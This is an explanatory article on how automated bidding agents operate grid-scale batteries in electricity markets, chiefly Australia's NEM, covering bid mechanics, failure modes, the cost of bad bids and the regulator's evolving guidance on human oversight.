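# Human oversight and override of automated bidding agents in electricity markets

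## How automated bidding works

Automated bidding uses software to determine and send the bids that power plants and batteries make in a wholesale electricity market. The software, called a bidding agent or, by regulators, an auto-bidder, determines at least one part of a bid (whether to make it, when, for how much energy, at what price) with little or no human action. The market participant, which is the company registered in the market, remains responsible for every bid its agent sends. Human oversight therefore consists of the controls that let this company monitor, limit, correct and stop the agent.

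Automation has gone furthest among grid-scale batteries. Much of the recent public evidence comes from Australia's National Electricity Market (NEM), which links the eastern and southern states. The Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) collects the bids, sets prices and tells units what to produce or consume. The Australian Energy Market Commission (AEMC) writes the market's rules, and the Australian Energy Regulator (AER) enforces them and monitors the market.

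### What a bid contains

To bid in the NEM, a participant states how many megawatts a unit offers in each of up to ten price bands for each five-minute dispatch interval. AEMO stacks the bids of all units from cheapest to most expensive, accepts as many as it needs to meet demand, and sets one price per region. It then sends each unit a dispatch target, the output or consumption that the unit must reach. Accepted units earn the regional price whatever they bid, so a unit's bid price affects whether it runs much more than what it earns.

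A battery that can charge or discharge at 100 MW and store 200 MWh moves 8.33 MWh in five minutes at full power (100 MW × 5/60 of an hour). At that rate, it runs from full to empty in two hours, or 24 dispatch intervals. If its owner offers 40 MW at A$150 per MWh and 60 MW at A$300 per MWh for one interval, and the regional price is A$200 per MWh, the battery gets a target of 40 MW.

A battery buys electricity as well as selling it. It used to take part in the NEM as two units, a generator and a load, but under the arrangements in AEMO's *Bidirectional unit price band bid validation* (2024) it submits one bid and receives one dispatch instruction. According to AEMO's *IESS BDU DUID bid format* (2023), that bid has ten bands for discharging and ten for charging. It also gives the maximum power available in each direction, how fast the battery can change its output and, optionally, limits on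 energy. Prices must rise from the first band to the tenth. Every charging band in use must have a lower price than every discharging band in use, because otherwise AEMO's calculation could result in an instruction to charge and discharge at once.

A participant can change the quantities in its bid for longer than it can change the prices. The ten prices become fixed at 12.30 pm on the day before dispatch, according to the AER's *Wholesale electricity market performance report 2026* (2026). After that, the participant can only rebid, which means changing its existing bid by moving megawatts from one price band to another. An owner who set no price between $300 and $5,000, for example, cannot offer energy at $900 on the dispatch day. Participants can rebid until just before the dispatch interval starts, and must give a reason each time. The AER calls both deadlines "gate closure". Only the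 last rebid before the second deadline enters the dispatch calculation, according to a March consultation paper (AER, 2026). The last valid bid is the standing bid, and AEMO keeps using it until a new one replaces it.

Batteries also earn money from a second product, frequency control ancillary services (FCAS). The frequency of an alternating-current grid drifts when supply and demand fall out of balance, and AEMO buys these services to correct it. Regulation services continuously make small corrections. Contingency services respond within a set time to a sudden disturbance, such as the failure of a large generator. A "raise" service adds power or cuts consumption, and a "lower" service does the opposite.

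Energy and reserves use the same capacity. In one worked example in AEMO's bid format, a unit that can charge or discharge at up to 100 MW offers up to 55 MW of six-second raise service. It can supply all 55 MW at any point between full charging and 45 MW of discharge. Above that, each extra megawatt of discharge reduces the raise service it can supply by one megawatt, reaching zero at 100 MW. An agent that plans energy sales without planning reserves will offer the same capacity twice.

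### What stored energy costs

A gas plant's bid starts from the price of gas. A battery's operator has already paid for the stored energy, so the main cost of selling it now is losing the chance to sell it later. This opportunity cost depends almost entirely on a forecast of later prices.

An example with invented prices shows the effect. At 5 pm, a 100 MW battery is half full, with 100 MWh, enough for one hour at full power. The price is $160 per MWh now, and the forecast is $300 for the hour from six, $180 for the hour from seven and low prices after that. Any energy sold now can't be sold at six, so the battery should not sell below $300. It should not buy either, because it already has enough energy to run at full power from six to seven, and any extra would have to wait until seven. If the battery returns 85% of the energy it takes in, a megawatt-hour bought now for $160 would bring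 in only 0.85 × $180 = $153.

A change in either the battery's charge or the price forecast can change its correct bid. If the battery were full, it would have enough energy for both of the better hours, and a sale at five would give up only the seven o'clock price, so its bid should fall to $180. If it were still half full but a new wind forecast cut the expected prices to $130 and $120, it should sell immediately at $160. In this second case, the correct bid drops by more than half even though nothing about the battery has changed.

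NEM prices can range from a floor of −$1,000 per MWh, at which generators pay to produce, to a cap of $20,300 in the financial year 2025–26. In the third quarter of 2025, the half-hourly energy price passed $5,000 seven times, all on 2 July and all in South Australia, according to the AER's *Electricity prices above $5,000 MWh* (2025). Planned network outages contributed to those prices, yet the day-ahead forecasts showed the high prices only intermittently. An owner who holds energy back for such a day forgoes revenue on ordinary evenings, and owners differ in how much they are willing to forgo. Modo Energy's *NEM battery bidding* (2026) lists portfolio needs, location and appetite for price risk among the reasons. It found that between January and April 2026, the best battery in each region captured 1.4 to 3 times the share of available revenue that the worst one did.

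### One turn of the cycle

A bidding agent repeats this valuation all day. Each time, it starts by reading telemetry from the battery's control system: the state of charge (the energy stored at that moment), the available power, and any faults. It also reads market data, typically the latest dispatch results and AEMO's five-minute forecasts for the intervals ahead, according to the AER's August 2026 compliance bulletin, *Automated bidding and utilisation of third-party services*.

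Next it forecasts a price for each coming interval, in the energy market and in the reserve markets, and looks for the most profitable plan that the battery can carry out. In its simplest textbook form the problem is short. Write p for the forecast price in an interval, d and c for the megawatts of discharge and charge, and s for the energy in store at the start. The agent chooses d and c for every interval so as to maximise the sum of

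p × (d − c) / 12

where the division by 12 turns megawatts over five minutes into megawatt-hours. Stored energy has to add up from one interval to the next:

next s = s + (0.85 × c − d) / 12

and s must stay between 0 and 200 MWh, with c and d each between 0 and 100 MW. Real systems add income from reserves, the wear that each cycle causes, warranty terms and the owner's own limits. Fluence (2026), an American supplier whose Mosaic software bids for many Australian batteries, describes three sets of constraints in a submission to the AER: the participant's prices and preferences, the market rules as written into the code, and the limits of the plant as telemetry reports them.

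The agent then turns the plan into a bid. To discharge at full power in the next interval, it moves 100 MW into a price band low enough for AEMO to accept. To hold energy back, it moves the capacity into a high-priced band. It also updates the available power, attaches the reason and sends the file. Modo Energy's *Rebidding in the NEM* (2025) found from bid data that most batteries shift capacity into lower bands close to dispatch to make sure they run.

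AEMO calculates and returns a target. The battery should then change its output at a constant rate from the old target to the new one, according to an article on WattClarity, an Australian site about the market. The NEM measures deviations every four seconds. A battery that ramps evenly from zero to 100 MW during the interval delivers about 4.2 MWh, then 8.33 MWh in the next interval if it stays at full power. The agent then repeats the process with the new state of charge and new prices.

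Fluence says that its system, when conditions warrant, sends a rebid every five minutes covering every remaining interval of AEMO's dispatch horizon. A single rebid can therefore change a battery's offered availability for many hours ahead. No step in this process requires a person, though people usually monitor it. Neoen, a French company that owns several large Australian batteries, opened a control room in Canberra in 2018, where it monitors its portfolio around the clock, and later built its own bidding algorithm, according to WattClarity's *Data Intensity of operating in the NEM, and implications for algorithmic bidding*.

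### Where there is no central dispatch

The NEM is a central dispatch market, in which the operator uses the bids to decide what each unit does in each interval. The organised wholesale markets of the United States work in broadly the same way. Continuous intraday markets in Europe, including Great Britain, instead match individual orders on an exchange, without an operator ranking all the bids every five minutes. A company posts an order to buy or sell a quantity of energy at a stated price for a stated delivery period. The order stays in an order book until another trader accepts the price, the company withdraws it, or it expires. Each match is a binding trade at its own price.

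Delivery periods are getting shorter. In March 2025, ACER, the European Union's agency for energy regulators, issued a decision that covers the adoption of 15-minute products in the coupled intraday market, according to the *Webinar Market Report 2025* (2025) from ENTSO-E, the association of transmission system operators. A 100 MW battery that sells its full output for one 15-minute period must deliver 25 MWh.

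An agent trading on a European exchange runs the same loop of reading, forecasting and optimising as one in Australia, but the effects differ if it stops sending updates. In Australia, the last bid stands, and the battery keeps receiving targets based on prices and quantities that nobody is updating. On a European exchange, counterparties can still accept the agent's open orders, and its completed trades add up to a position for each delivery period. The company can cancel the open orders, but it still holds the position and must deliver the energy, trade out before the market closes, or pay for the imbalance afterwards.

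### Rules, optimisers and learning systems

Agents reach bids in different ways, which affects how well a person can check them. A rule-based agent applies instructions that someone wrote in advance, such as discharging when the price passes $300 and the battery holds more than 50 MWh, or cutting the stated availability when an inverter fails. An engineer can read the rule and predict the bid. An optimising agent solves a planning problem like the one above. Few people could guess its answer, but a reviewer with the inputs, settings and software version can in principle rerun the calculation and get the same bid.

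A learning agent derives its behaviour from data. It may learn only to forecast prices, while an optimiser decides what to bid within fixed limits, which is how Fluence describes Mosaic. Or it may learn the bidding itself, for example through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a reward such as profit, and gradually favours the actions that earned more. Such a program may have no explicit plan for a reviewer to inspect, and retraining can change how it responds to the same market conditions.

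Fluence told the AER that this second kind of learning would be impractical for batteries, because the algorithms cannot reliably respect physical limits such as warranty terms. Fluence sells a competing design and was arguing against new regulation of bidding software. Its argument also has a gap, since a company could let a learned policy propose bids and then apply fixed limits to them. The claim may well be right about what suppliers sell today, but it gives little reason to expect that to last, and the AER's consultation paper forecasts a significant increase in machine learning for commercial bidding.

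The same paper distinguishes "auto-bidding", which follows pre-defined instructions, from an "AI system", which infers from its inputs how to generate outputs and may supply inputs to auto-bidding. It also distinguishes bidding that reflects what the plant can do from bidding meant to improve the owner's commercial position. These are hard to separate in practice because, as Fluence points out, a change in commercial plans nearly always changes the energy and power a battery will have available later, so a single rebid often reflects both.

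### How common bidding agents are

In its August 2026 bulletin, the AER stated that auto-bidding accounts for "the vast majority of rebids made by renewable and battery resources", but it gave no percentage. Its definition is broad and includes software that determines only the timing of a bid, even if a trader picked every price. Fluence, a software supplier, says that a trader often changes a setting and the algorithm then builds and submits the rebid. The AER's statement therefore supports the view that software sends most battery rebids, but it is much weaker evidence of how many reflect a decision a person made that day.

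Other accounts also describe automated bidding as widespread. In a July 2024 paper on collusion, AEMC staff wrote that pricing algorithms were already pervasive in the NEM. Declan Kelly of the energy company Flow Power writes in *Bidding algorithms*, a WattClarity opinion piece defending the software, that every large battery in the market uses some form of bidding platform. He argues that a battery without one would lose to its competitors or need a large team of traders. This is plausible given the money at stake. By his figures, an average battery earned $150,000 per megawatt in 2024, or $15 million for a 100 MW battery. Some of the software is also widely shared. Fluence's system served more than 20 grid-scale batteries by August 2025, according to a company talk that WattClarity published.

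The volume of bids gives a harder measure, though an indirect one. The AER's performance report has these counts for the whole NEM:

| Millions of bids | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All bids | 6.8 | 79 |
| Initial bids | 1.5 | 6.5 |
| Rebids | 5.4 | 73 |
| Rebids by batteries | 2.6 | 49 |
| Bids in the energy market alone | 1.3 | 12 |

Seventy-three million rebids a year is about 200,000 a day, or more than two every second. New plants explain only a small part of the growth. The number of registered units rose from 295 to 420, while annual bids per unit rose from about 23,000 to 189,000. The AER attributes the growth mainly to batteries, whose rebids account for 64% of the increase in all bids, and partly to an October 2021 reform that introduced five-minute settlement and so rewarded faster reactions.

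These totals cover the energy market and all the reserve markets, so one change of plan can add several bids to the count. Reserves made up 68 million of the bids in 2025. Modo Energy, which looked only at energy bids, reports about 30,000 a day in 2025, up from 5,000 in 2021. The 2025 rate is roughly 11 million a year, close to the regulator's 12 million. Some rebids are also replaced by later ones within the same dispatch interval, so they never reach the dispatch calculation for it. Modo Energy found that batteries which rebid more often did not capture more of the available revenue, and that batteries with the same software could perform very differently.

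The nearest figures for Europe cover how orders reach the exchange. The power exchange EPEX SPOT (2024) reported that in March 2024 about 86% of traded orders on its continuous market came from applications connected through a programming interface, up from 71% in 2020. By volume the share was 68%, up from 44%. The rest came through the exchange's own trading screen. People can also place orders through connected applications, so these figures do not measure how much of the trading is decided by software.

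No count of NEM rebids for the whole of 2026 exists yet. Grid-scale batteries produce most rebids, and their capacity has kept growing. It more than doubled in the year to June 2026 and now exceeds 9 GW, according to AEMO's *How Australia's energy markets are evolving*.

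## Why a battery leaves little time to correct a bad bid

A grid-scale battery can go from charging at full power to discharging at full power within one dispatch interval, so a bad bid can take full effect in five minutes or less. Correcting it usually takes longer, because a rebid sent after an interval has started takes effect only in the next one. Suppose a faulty bid enters AEMO's calculation for the interval from 5.00 to 5.05 pm. If a trader sees the wrong target at 5.01 and sends a corrected bid by 5.04, the error is limited to that interval. If the trader needs until 5.07 to work out the cause, the error continues through the next interval and the battery only starts to recover at 5.10.

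Control rooms often work to deadlines longer than a dispatch interval. Ellise Janetzki of Overwatch Energy, which runs control rooms for power stations, writes in WattClarity's *Dispatch, trading and bidding* that the Australian Energy Regulator gives participants at most 15 minutes to respond to an instruction from the Australian Energy Market Operator's controllers. A battery goes through three five-minute dispatch intervals in that time.

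### What can go wrong, and what an operator sees first

Stale data can be hard to notice because the agent keeps working. If the forecast feed freezes at $5,000 per MWh for seven o'clock, the agent will hold its energy in a high price band all evening, even after AEMO has cut the forecast to $150. The first sign is a timestamp that has stopped advancing, or a bid that stays the same while the market moves. Current data can also be wrong. If telemetry reports 100 MW of available power after half the inverters have tripped, the operator will see output level off at 50 MW against a target of 100 MW.

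Battery software often records discharge as a positive number and charge as a negative one, and a sign error swaps them. If the error is inside the agent, the agent submits a wrong bid. AEMO's target matches that bid and the battery follows the target, so no alarm for missed targets goes off. The operator's first clue is a target to charge when the plan was to sell. If the error is between AEMO's target and the battery's controller, the bid and target are correct, and the operator sees measured power moving away from the target within seconds.

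A battery's controller estimates the state of charge from measurements such as voltage and current, and the estimate can drift. If it shows 60 MWh when the battery holds 40, the agent will sell 20 MWh that the battery does not have, and at 100 MW the battery will run out 12 minutes early. The operator sees output fall below target while the display still shows stored energy, or sees the reading suddenly drop. A reading that is too low produces neither sign, because the battery keeps energy it could have sold. Fluence, which sells a remedy, says on its company blog that inaccurate readings lead to both power cutbacks and stranded energy.

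Even when every component works, a bad forecast can leave a battery empty at the wrong time. According to the AER, forecasts missed all three half-hours in which the New South Wales price exceeded $5,000 in the last quarter of 2025. The operator first sees a widening gap between forecast and actual prices, often with a burst of rebids. Revenue alone doesn't reliably show whether the software failed. In Energy-Storage.news' *Decisions look obvious after the event. They rarely are in real time*, Sahand Karimi, head of the software company OptiGrid, describes sharply different results among 15 South Australian batteries during one evening of extreme prices in June 2026. Poor software may explain some of that spread, but differences in stored energy, contracts and appetite for risk would also cause results to vary.

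A software update may change how the agent behaves even if the market and the battery stay the same. The operator would see the bidding pattern shift suddenly at the time of the release. In 2012, a faulty release led the American broker Knight Capital to send many unintended share orders. Updates to the plant can also do damage. At the Hornsdale Power Reserve in South Australia, new settings left the battery unable to supply reserves it had sold, according to CommBar Matters' *HPR penalised $900,000 for contraventions relating to provision of back-up services*. Smaller configuration changes matter too. Karimi told Energy-Storage.news that warranty limits can produce "weird outcomes" if they are badly built into the trading strategy.

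When the agent loses its connection to AEMO, the standing bid stays in force and the battery appears to run normally for a while. The first sign of trouble is a missing acknowledgement for the latest rebid. If the standing bid offers 100 MW at a price the market accepts, a battery holding 100 MWh will be empty after an hour. AEMO will then keep sending targets that the battery can't meet, because the bid still offers 100 MW.

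### What a wrong turn costs the owner

These faults can cost the owner money, leave others short of energy or reserves that the battery had sold, or disturb the whole market if many batteries move together. The owner's loss is the easiest to calculate. A battery that charges at full power when it should discharge pays for energy it should not have bought, and misses the revenue from energy it should have sold. Its loss is about

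2 × power × time × price

At 100 MW and a price of $20,000 per MWh, the loss over one five-minute interval is 2 × 100 × 5/60 × 20,000, or about $333,000. After three intervals it reaches $1 million. The Australian price cap rose from $20,300 to $23,200 per MWh on 1 July 2026. At the new cap, the loss is about $387,000 for one interval and $1.16 million for three. The AEMC adjusts the cap for inflation each year, and a rule it made in December 2023 also raises the base value in steps until July 2027.

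The formula slightly overstates the loss, because the battery ends up with more energy that it can sell later. If later prices are $100 and the battery returns 85% of what it takes in, that energy is worth about $1,500, which is small compared with $387,000. On a calm day, with a price of $100 both now and later, the resale value offsets most of the loss, and the same five-minute mistake costs about $125. A serious fault can therefore go unnoticed in ordinary trading and become expensive on the first day of extreme prices.

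In the NEM, a bid alone will rarely cause the full loss at the cap. AEMO accepts an offer to charge only if the owner is willing to pay at least the regional price, so the bid would have to offer to pay the cap. Such a bid could not also offer to discharge, because charging bands must have lower prices than discharging bands. A controller that reverses a correct target can cause the full loss more easily. A bid that wrongly declares the battery unavailable leaves it idle, which costs half the full loss, or about $193,000 per interval at the cap.

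A thermal unit gives its owner more time. Suppose a coal or gas unit and a battery are both producing 100 MW at the cap price when a fault strikes. The thermal unit starts to shut down at 5 MW a minute. The battery moves evenly to full charging over the first five minutes and stays there. Leaving aside fuel savings and the value of stored energy, the losses build up like this:

| Minutes since the fault | Thermal unit: gap in output | Thermal unit: total loss | Battery: gap in output | Battery: total loss |
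|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 MW | $24,000 | 200 MW | $193,000 |
| 10 | 50 MW | $97,000 | 200 MW | $580,000 |
| 15 | 75 MW | $218,000 | 200 MW | $967,000 |

In the first five-minute interval, the battery loses only half of the $387,000 above because it spends that interval switching between charging and discharging. That is still eight times as much as the thermal unit loses in the same five minutes.

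The speed that makes a battery's errors expensive is also valuable when the grid needs power quickly. On 12 January 2026, Tasmania suddenly lost its only link to the mainland, and up to 494 MW of cheap hydro generation could not ramp up fast enough, according to the AER's *Significant electricity prices January to March 2026* (2026). The AER concluded that, all else being equal, the high prices would probably not have occurred if those units had been able to ramp near their maximum rates.

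Once a battery has sold its energy on a bad bid, it must recharge before it can sell again, even if the bid is corrected. On 22 June 2026, the South Australian price averaged $20,300/MWh, the cap at the time, over the half-hour to 8 am, according to the AER's *Significant electricity prices April to June 2026* (2026). A 100 MW battery with 50 MWh stored could have earned about $1 million in those 30 minutes. If a fault had made it sell that energy the evening before at $200/MWh, its owner would have received $10,000. Recharging overnight would have been hard because there was very little wind power.

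### Energy and reserves that do not arrive

A battery that follows a bad bid mainly hurts its owner, because AEMO knows what the battery will do and can schedule other units around it. If the battery misses its target instead, others must fill the gap. When a unit's output strays beyond set thresholds, AEMO declares it non-conforming and applies a constraint that fixes it at its actual output in the dispatch calculation, so the rest of the market rebalances around it. Modo Energy's *Australia*, an article on these events, points out that no automatic penalty follows. A separate scheme of frequency performance payments rewards or charges units according to whether they help restore frequency, not whether they met their targets.

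Coal units received more non-conformance notices between 2020 and 2024 than all other technologies combined, but in 2025 batteries received the most. Modo Energy attributes this to new batteries in their test phase, when operators calibrate control systems, tune bidding algorithms and check response times. Notices are most frequent in a unit's first year and then fall sharply. Most events happen at low prices and cost little. The 2025 count therefore reflects the many new batteries more than any proven weakness in bidding software, although the test phase is also when faults in that software should appear.

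The Waratah battery in New South Wales is a large example from that phase. On 29 August 2025, AEMO declared it non-conforming by −638 MW from 11.55 am to 12.05 pm, according to the market notice reproduced in WattClarity's *Looking more at (commissioning) operations at Waratah BESS through August 2025*. The gap was more than six times the full output of the 100 MW battery in the examples here. The notice gives no cause. A fault in the bidding agent or the plant controller could produce such a notice, as could a test that went off schedule.

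A much smaller error can also make reserves unavailable. On 20 April 2026, a planned line outage created a risk that Queensland would separate from the rest of the grid, so the state had to supply its own frequency reserves. At 5.30 pm it needed 180 MW of the service that responds within one second when frequency is too high. Neoen's Western Downs Battery had offered 122 MW of it at a low price, on condition that its energy output stayed at or below 255 MW. The battery's energy dispatch for that interval was 255.57 MW, up from 252.27 MW five minutes earlier. That was 0.57 MW over the limit, so AEMO's calculation could not use any of the 122 MW.

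The Brendale Battery exceeded its own limit by 0.22 MW in the same interval, which removed another 112 MW. AEMO then needed 23 MW of expensive reserve, and the price reached $15,800 per MW. No other five-minute price in that half-hour was above $1.84. The interval added $237,000 to the cost of the service in Queensland, about half of the quarter's total. The AER describes the cause as technical limits on what the units could provide and does not allege a software fault. AEMO never bought the reserve, so neither battery failed to deliver anything it had sold. The case shows how closely an agent has to coordinate energy and reserves.

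If AEMO buys a reserve that the unit cannot supply, the failure may stay hidden for months, because contingency reserves act only after a disturbance. The Federal Court of Australia ordered one company to pay $2.8 million because, in 29,406 trading intervals between December 2019 and May 2020, it did not ensure that its unit could meet its latest reserve offer. The court's order calls the unit an "ancillary service generating unit", a term that also covers ordinary power stations, so the case is not evidence about batteries or their software.

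Enforcement over missed dispatch targets remains rare, according to Modo Energy. The electricity market summary in the AER's *Annual compliance and enforcement report 2025–26* (2026) lists guidance documents and a consultation, but no penalty over a battery's bids. The lack of penalties is weak evidence that the bids were sound, because an investigation can take years and many errors cost only the owner money.

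In *Wholesale market arrangements for battery energy storage systems*, New Zealand's regulator, the Electricity Authority, proposes that by the end of 2027 the dispatch software should limit each battery to what its stored energy allows. Transpower (2026), the system operator, supports such limits within each trading period in a submission of the same name. In the NEM, where energy limits in bids are optional, this safeguard would stop an empty battery from receiving targets it cannot meet after its agent loses contact. It would not help if the state of charge were misread, because the dispatch software would use the same wrong number.

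### When many batteries move together

The NEM's batteries are now large enough as a group to move market prices. On 11 August 2026 they discharged at a record 4,325 MW, and their combined output swings by about 8.3 GW between midday charging and evening discharge. Both figures come from an analysis by the adviser Geoff Eldridge, reported in Energy-Storage.news' *One market into many*. The article also cites AEMO data showing that battery discharge set the price in 46% of evening-peak intervals in the second quarter of 2026. A faulty update to software that many batteries share could therefore affect prices for every buyer in a region.

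The effect on frequency depends on whether the batteries follow their targets. If a common error makes many of them withdraw their bids, AEMO schedules more expensive units and the price rises. If they deviate from their targets without warning, supply and demand fall out of balance, and frequency moves until reserves respond. A single 100 MW battery that jumped from full charging to full discharge would add 200 MW, more than the 180 MW of one-second reserve that Queensland required at 5.30 pm on 20 April. If the state had separated from the rest of the grid then, that reserve alone could not have offset the change.

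Prices in South Australia on 21 and 22 June 2026 illustrate the effect of a simultaneous battery withdrawal that AEMO could foresee. The weather was cold, demand was high, and wind farms with a combined capacity of 2,766 MW produced 85 MW on average. Network limits also reduced imports from Victoria. Batteries discharged heavily during the evening peak on 21 June and began to run low. They offered an average of 759 MW in the hour before 7.35 pm, but between 119 and 572 MW during the high-priced intervals from then until 8.30 pm.

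The batteries had little chance to recharge overnight. As prices spiked the next morning, battery offers dropped from 326 MW to 1 MW, and at 8.05 and 8.10 am there were none. The Australian Energy Regulator describes this as a cascading reduction in the state of charge.

Small withdrawals mattered because the margins were thin. At 7.50 pm on 21 June, AEMO needed only 16 MW of high-priced capacity, and four companies had each removed more cheap battery capacity than that before the interval. AGL had removed 50 MW, citing a change in capability, and Neoen 54 MW, citing its state of charge. Vena Energy had removed 35 MW and Iberdrola 22 MW, both citing changes in forecast prices.

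The AER attributes the June prices to demand, low wind, network limits and rebidding, and does not list faulty software as a cause. The batteries also had reason to act alike, because the same cold, windless evening drained them all. A company whose battery is nearly empty has to withdraw its offer, whether a person or a program makes the change. A withdrawal prompted by a new price forecast is harder to judge from outside, because it may be a prudent choice to save energy for a later interval, a forecasting error, or an attempt to profit from scarcity. The AER's *Wholesale electricity markets performance report* (2026) found no sign of sustained market power across the NEM, but added that automation, battery bidding and portfolio behaviour are making conduct harder to assess.

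Rebidding contributes to only some price spikes. In the first quarter of 2026, the AER investigated 55 significant five-minute prices and found that rebids contributed to 14 of them. Those rebids removed between 15 and 200 MW of low-priced capacity, for technical and commercial reasons. A bad bid can also distort a market when no battery is involved. In November 2023, a mistaken day-ahead offer in Finland pushed prices far below zero.

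Evidence on how bidding agents behave under stress is thin. In *Rebidding and Technical Parameters Guideline* (2026), a March submission to the AER, the Australian Financial Markets Association, whose more than 140 members include major NEM participants, said its members had noted the market's limited experience of how auto-bidders behave in such periods. The June event came less than three months later, and the AER's account of it groups rebids by company and reason but does not separate automatic bids from manual ones. In a guest post on WattClarity, Greg Williams calls for more research into how automatic rebidding affects prices and competition.

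### Why batteries need fast rebids all the same

Battery suppliers reply that fast automatic rebids also prevent errors. Tesla (2026), which sells the bidding software Autobidder, told the AER that batteries "must utilise algorithmic bidding to remain compliant with market rules". Its main reason is that a battery's charge can change quickly and unexpectedly. When a battery helps control frequency, for example, nobody knows in advance how much energy will flow in or out. Some batteries must also hold energy back for contracts outside the market, such as the scheme under which the Victorian Big Battery protects the grid.

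Participants must ensure that their plant can comply with its bids at all times, under a rule that the AER cites in its August bulletin. Suppose a battery storing 50 MWh bids 100 MW for the next two hours. If AEMO dispatches all 100 MW, the battery runs out after 30 minutes and can no longer comply with the bid, whereas at 40 MW it lasts 75 minutes. Because the timing depends on AEMO's decisions, a trader can't write the correct sequence of bids in advance. A person or an automated system has to keep updating the bid, for up to 288 dispatch intervals a day.

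Neoen's rebids in South Australia fit this account. From 7.02 pm on 21 June, the company removed 144 MW of low-priced capacity at its Blyth Battery in several steps, because the state of charge was lower than it had forecast. This contributed to a high price at 7.45 pm. If Neoen had left the bid unchanged and the battery had run short of energy, AEMO would have scheduled power that the battery could not deliver.

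AFMA also considers frequent rebids normal for batteries and is not concerned by their growth in itself, although some of its members worry that late rebids disconnect dispatch from efficient price signals. Tesla and many of AFMA's members have a commercial interest in this view. The AEMC does not sell bidding software, and one of its papers describes auto-bidding as useful for managing extremely complex systems and says it contributes to lower prices, according to RenewEconomy.

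The argument is strongest for the part of a bid that states what the battery can physically do. A simple rule can reduce the offered megawatts as the battery empties, and few people would want a trader to do that by hand all night. The argument is weaker for changing prices every five minutes. Each new forecast does change a battery's opportunity cost, as Tesla says, but an out-of-date price mostly costs the owner money, whereas AEMO can be left short of power if the battery's stated availability is out of date.

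For the same reason, switching off a faulty agent can leave a standing bid that is accurate at first and false half an hour later. Tesla suggests another way to leave room for people, which is to allow one automatic rebid per dispatch interval and expect any further rebid to be a manual correction of an erroneous one. This would reduce the number of rebids and make human corrections easier to find in the records. But if an agent detected its own mistake, the mistake would stand until the next interval unless a trader was watching and could send a correction in the few minutes left.

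## Who answers for an automated bid and what the rules require

In Australia, the European Union, Great Britain and the United States, a market participant is liable for a bid that breaks the market's rules even if a program wrote the bid and no employee saw it. EU law also requires the company to control the program. Australia's binding rules apply to the bids, and the regulator only advises companies on how to control their software. Great Britain and the United States have general rules against false or manipulative bids, but no rules specific to bidding agents in the physical electricity market.

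A company that runs its bidding agent without limits, tests or supervision is breaking the law in the EU, even if every bid is accurate. The same company would not be breaking the law in Australia, although the Australian Energy Regulator would probably consider its set-up risky. If the agent sends a false bid, the company is in breach in both places.

### Australia's binding duties

In its August 2026 bulletin, the AER gives three examples of duties that apply to every bid, whether a person or a program made it. All three come from the National Electricity Rules, which have legal force. Clause 3.8.22 requires participants to give a reason for each rebid, and clause 3.8.22A prohibits false or misleading bids and rebids. Clause 4.9.8 requires participants to ensure that their plant can comply with its bids at all times.

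As EnergyAustralia, a large retailer that controls more than 5,000 MW of generation, told the AER in a submission, a rebid reason has to be brief, specific and verifiable. "AEMO's 7 pm price forecast fell from $300 to $180 at 5.05 pm" would probably meet that standard, because the regulator can compare it with the market operator's forecasts, but "portfolio optimisation" would not. EnergyAustralia warned of a compliance risk where software reallocates a battery's energy and constructs the reason afterwards. It added that every rebid must comply, even if a later rebid replaces it before dispatch.

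Clause 3.8.22A is harder to apply to software because it depends partly on intention. A bid counts as misleading if, when making it, the participant had no genuine intention to honour it or no reasonable basis for expecting to. A court may infer this from a pattern of conduct. Suppose that all afternoon an agent offers 100 MW at $100 for six o'clock, but its settings always move that capacity to $15,000 five minutes before dispatch. Although no trader lied about any bid, the company chose those settings, and a court could conclude from the pattern that it never meant to honour the $100 offer.

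The duty in clause 4.9.8 doesn't depend on intention. If a faulty sensor overstates a battery's stored energy and the agent offers output that the battery can't deliver, the company can still be in breach. The $2.8 million penalty for undeliverable reserves, described earlier, was for breaching a duty of this kind.

Some software faults break none of these rules. An agent with a poor price forecast may sell all its energy too early and too cheaply, but if the battery can deliver what it offers and the stated reasons are true, only the owner loses money. A frozen data feed is less clear-cut. The agent's stated reason may be false if it keeps rebidding and cites a forecast that AEMO has since replaced, but it gives no new reason if it leaves the old bid in place.

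Competition law also applies. When a participant bids through a supplier, the AER expects the bids to reflect the participant's own plant, portfolio and commercial aims. It also warns that cartel conduct can lead to criminal or civil penalties. The federal government has separately consulted on strengthening its law against energy market misconduct. Fluence argued that the existing rules on bidding and collusion make such changes unnecessary. Tesla supported the aim of covering manipulation across several markets, but warned of significant costs for companies and regulators.

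### From proposals in March to advice in August

The AER decided to cover automated bidding in a guideline review required by a rule on another subject. The Australian Energy Market Commission made that rule in December 2024 to let groups of home batteries and other small resources take part in central dispatch. It required the AER to review its Rebidding and Technical Parameters Guideline, which explains how the AER monitors and enforces the rules on rebids, by 30 September 2026. The guideline's last substantive review was in 2019. The AER published a consultation paper for the new review on 3 March 2026.

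In that paper, the AER proposed stating in the guideline that a participant is still in breach when its software causes non-compliance, and that a supplier involved in the breach may also be liable. Participants using another company's software "must maintain appropriate oversight", and all users of bidding software would need suitable processes for managing risk. The AER also suggested adding the letters AB to the reason category of each automated rebid.

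Further proposals would have needed changes to the National Electricity Rules. Under them, participants would need enough staff and technology to avoid interfering with the market's efficiency and integrity, and to prevent false, misleading or manipulative conduct within or across markets. They would also have to certify, test, govern and record each bidding model, and be able to suspend, limit or amend it at any time. The AER presented these duties as ideas for comment and did not draft any rules.

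The AER had planned to publish a draft guideline on 10 June and a final decision on 16 September. AEMO then proposed to pause and reset the reform for small resources. In June, the AER postponed the guideline so it could make all the amendments in one process once the reform was settled. It said it would consider the existing submissions when it reopened the consultation, and would issue separate guidance on automated bidding in the meantime.

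The AER published that guidance as a compliance bulletin on 5 August. The bulletin has no legal force, and the AER notes in it that only the courts can definitively interpret the law. Mondaq's legal commentary *Electricity Market Participants On Notice* agrees that the bulletin creates no new obligations.

The AER softened its language between the March consultation paper and the August bulletin. It changed "must" to "should" in the statement that participants maintain appropriate oversight, and "high risk" to "higher risk" in its description of an arrangement. The bulletin also omits the AB label, the certification duty and the ability to suspend models. But its advice on oversight covers software that participants develop themselves, whereas the March paper mentioned only third-party services. EnergyAustralia had asked for the same expectations to apply to both.

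The advice may still matter in an investigation, because the AER says it will consider all the circumstances of each case. A company that ignored published guidance would find it harder to show it had taken care. The AER says that oversight and due diligence reduce the risk of non-compliance, but it doesn't offer good oversight as a defence.

### The test of being able to verify or adjust a bid

The bulletin's most specific advice concerns bids that software sends straight to AEMO. The AER considers the risk higher if this happens "without the ability for the Market Participant to verify or adjust the bid", because the participant then cannot independently verify that the bid complies with the law.

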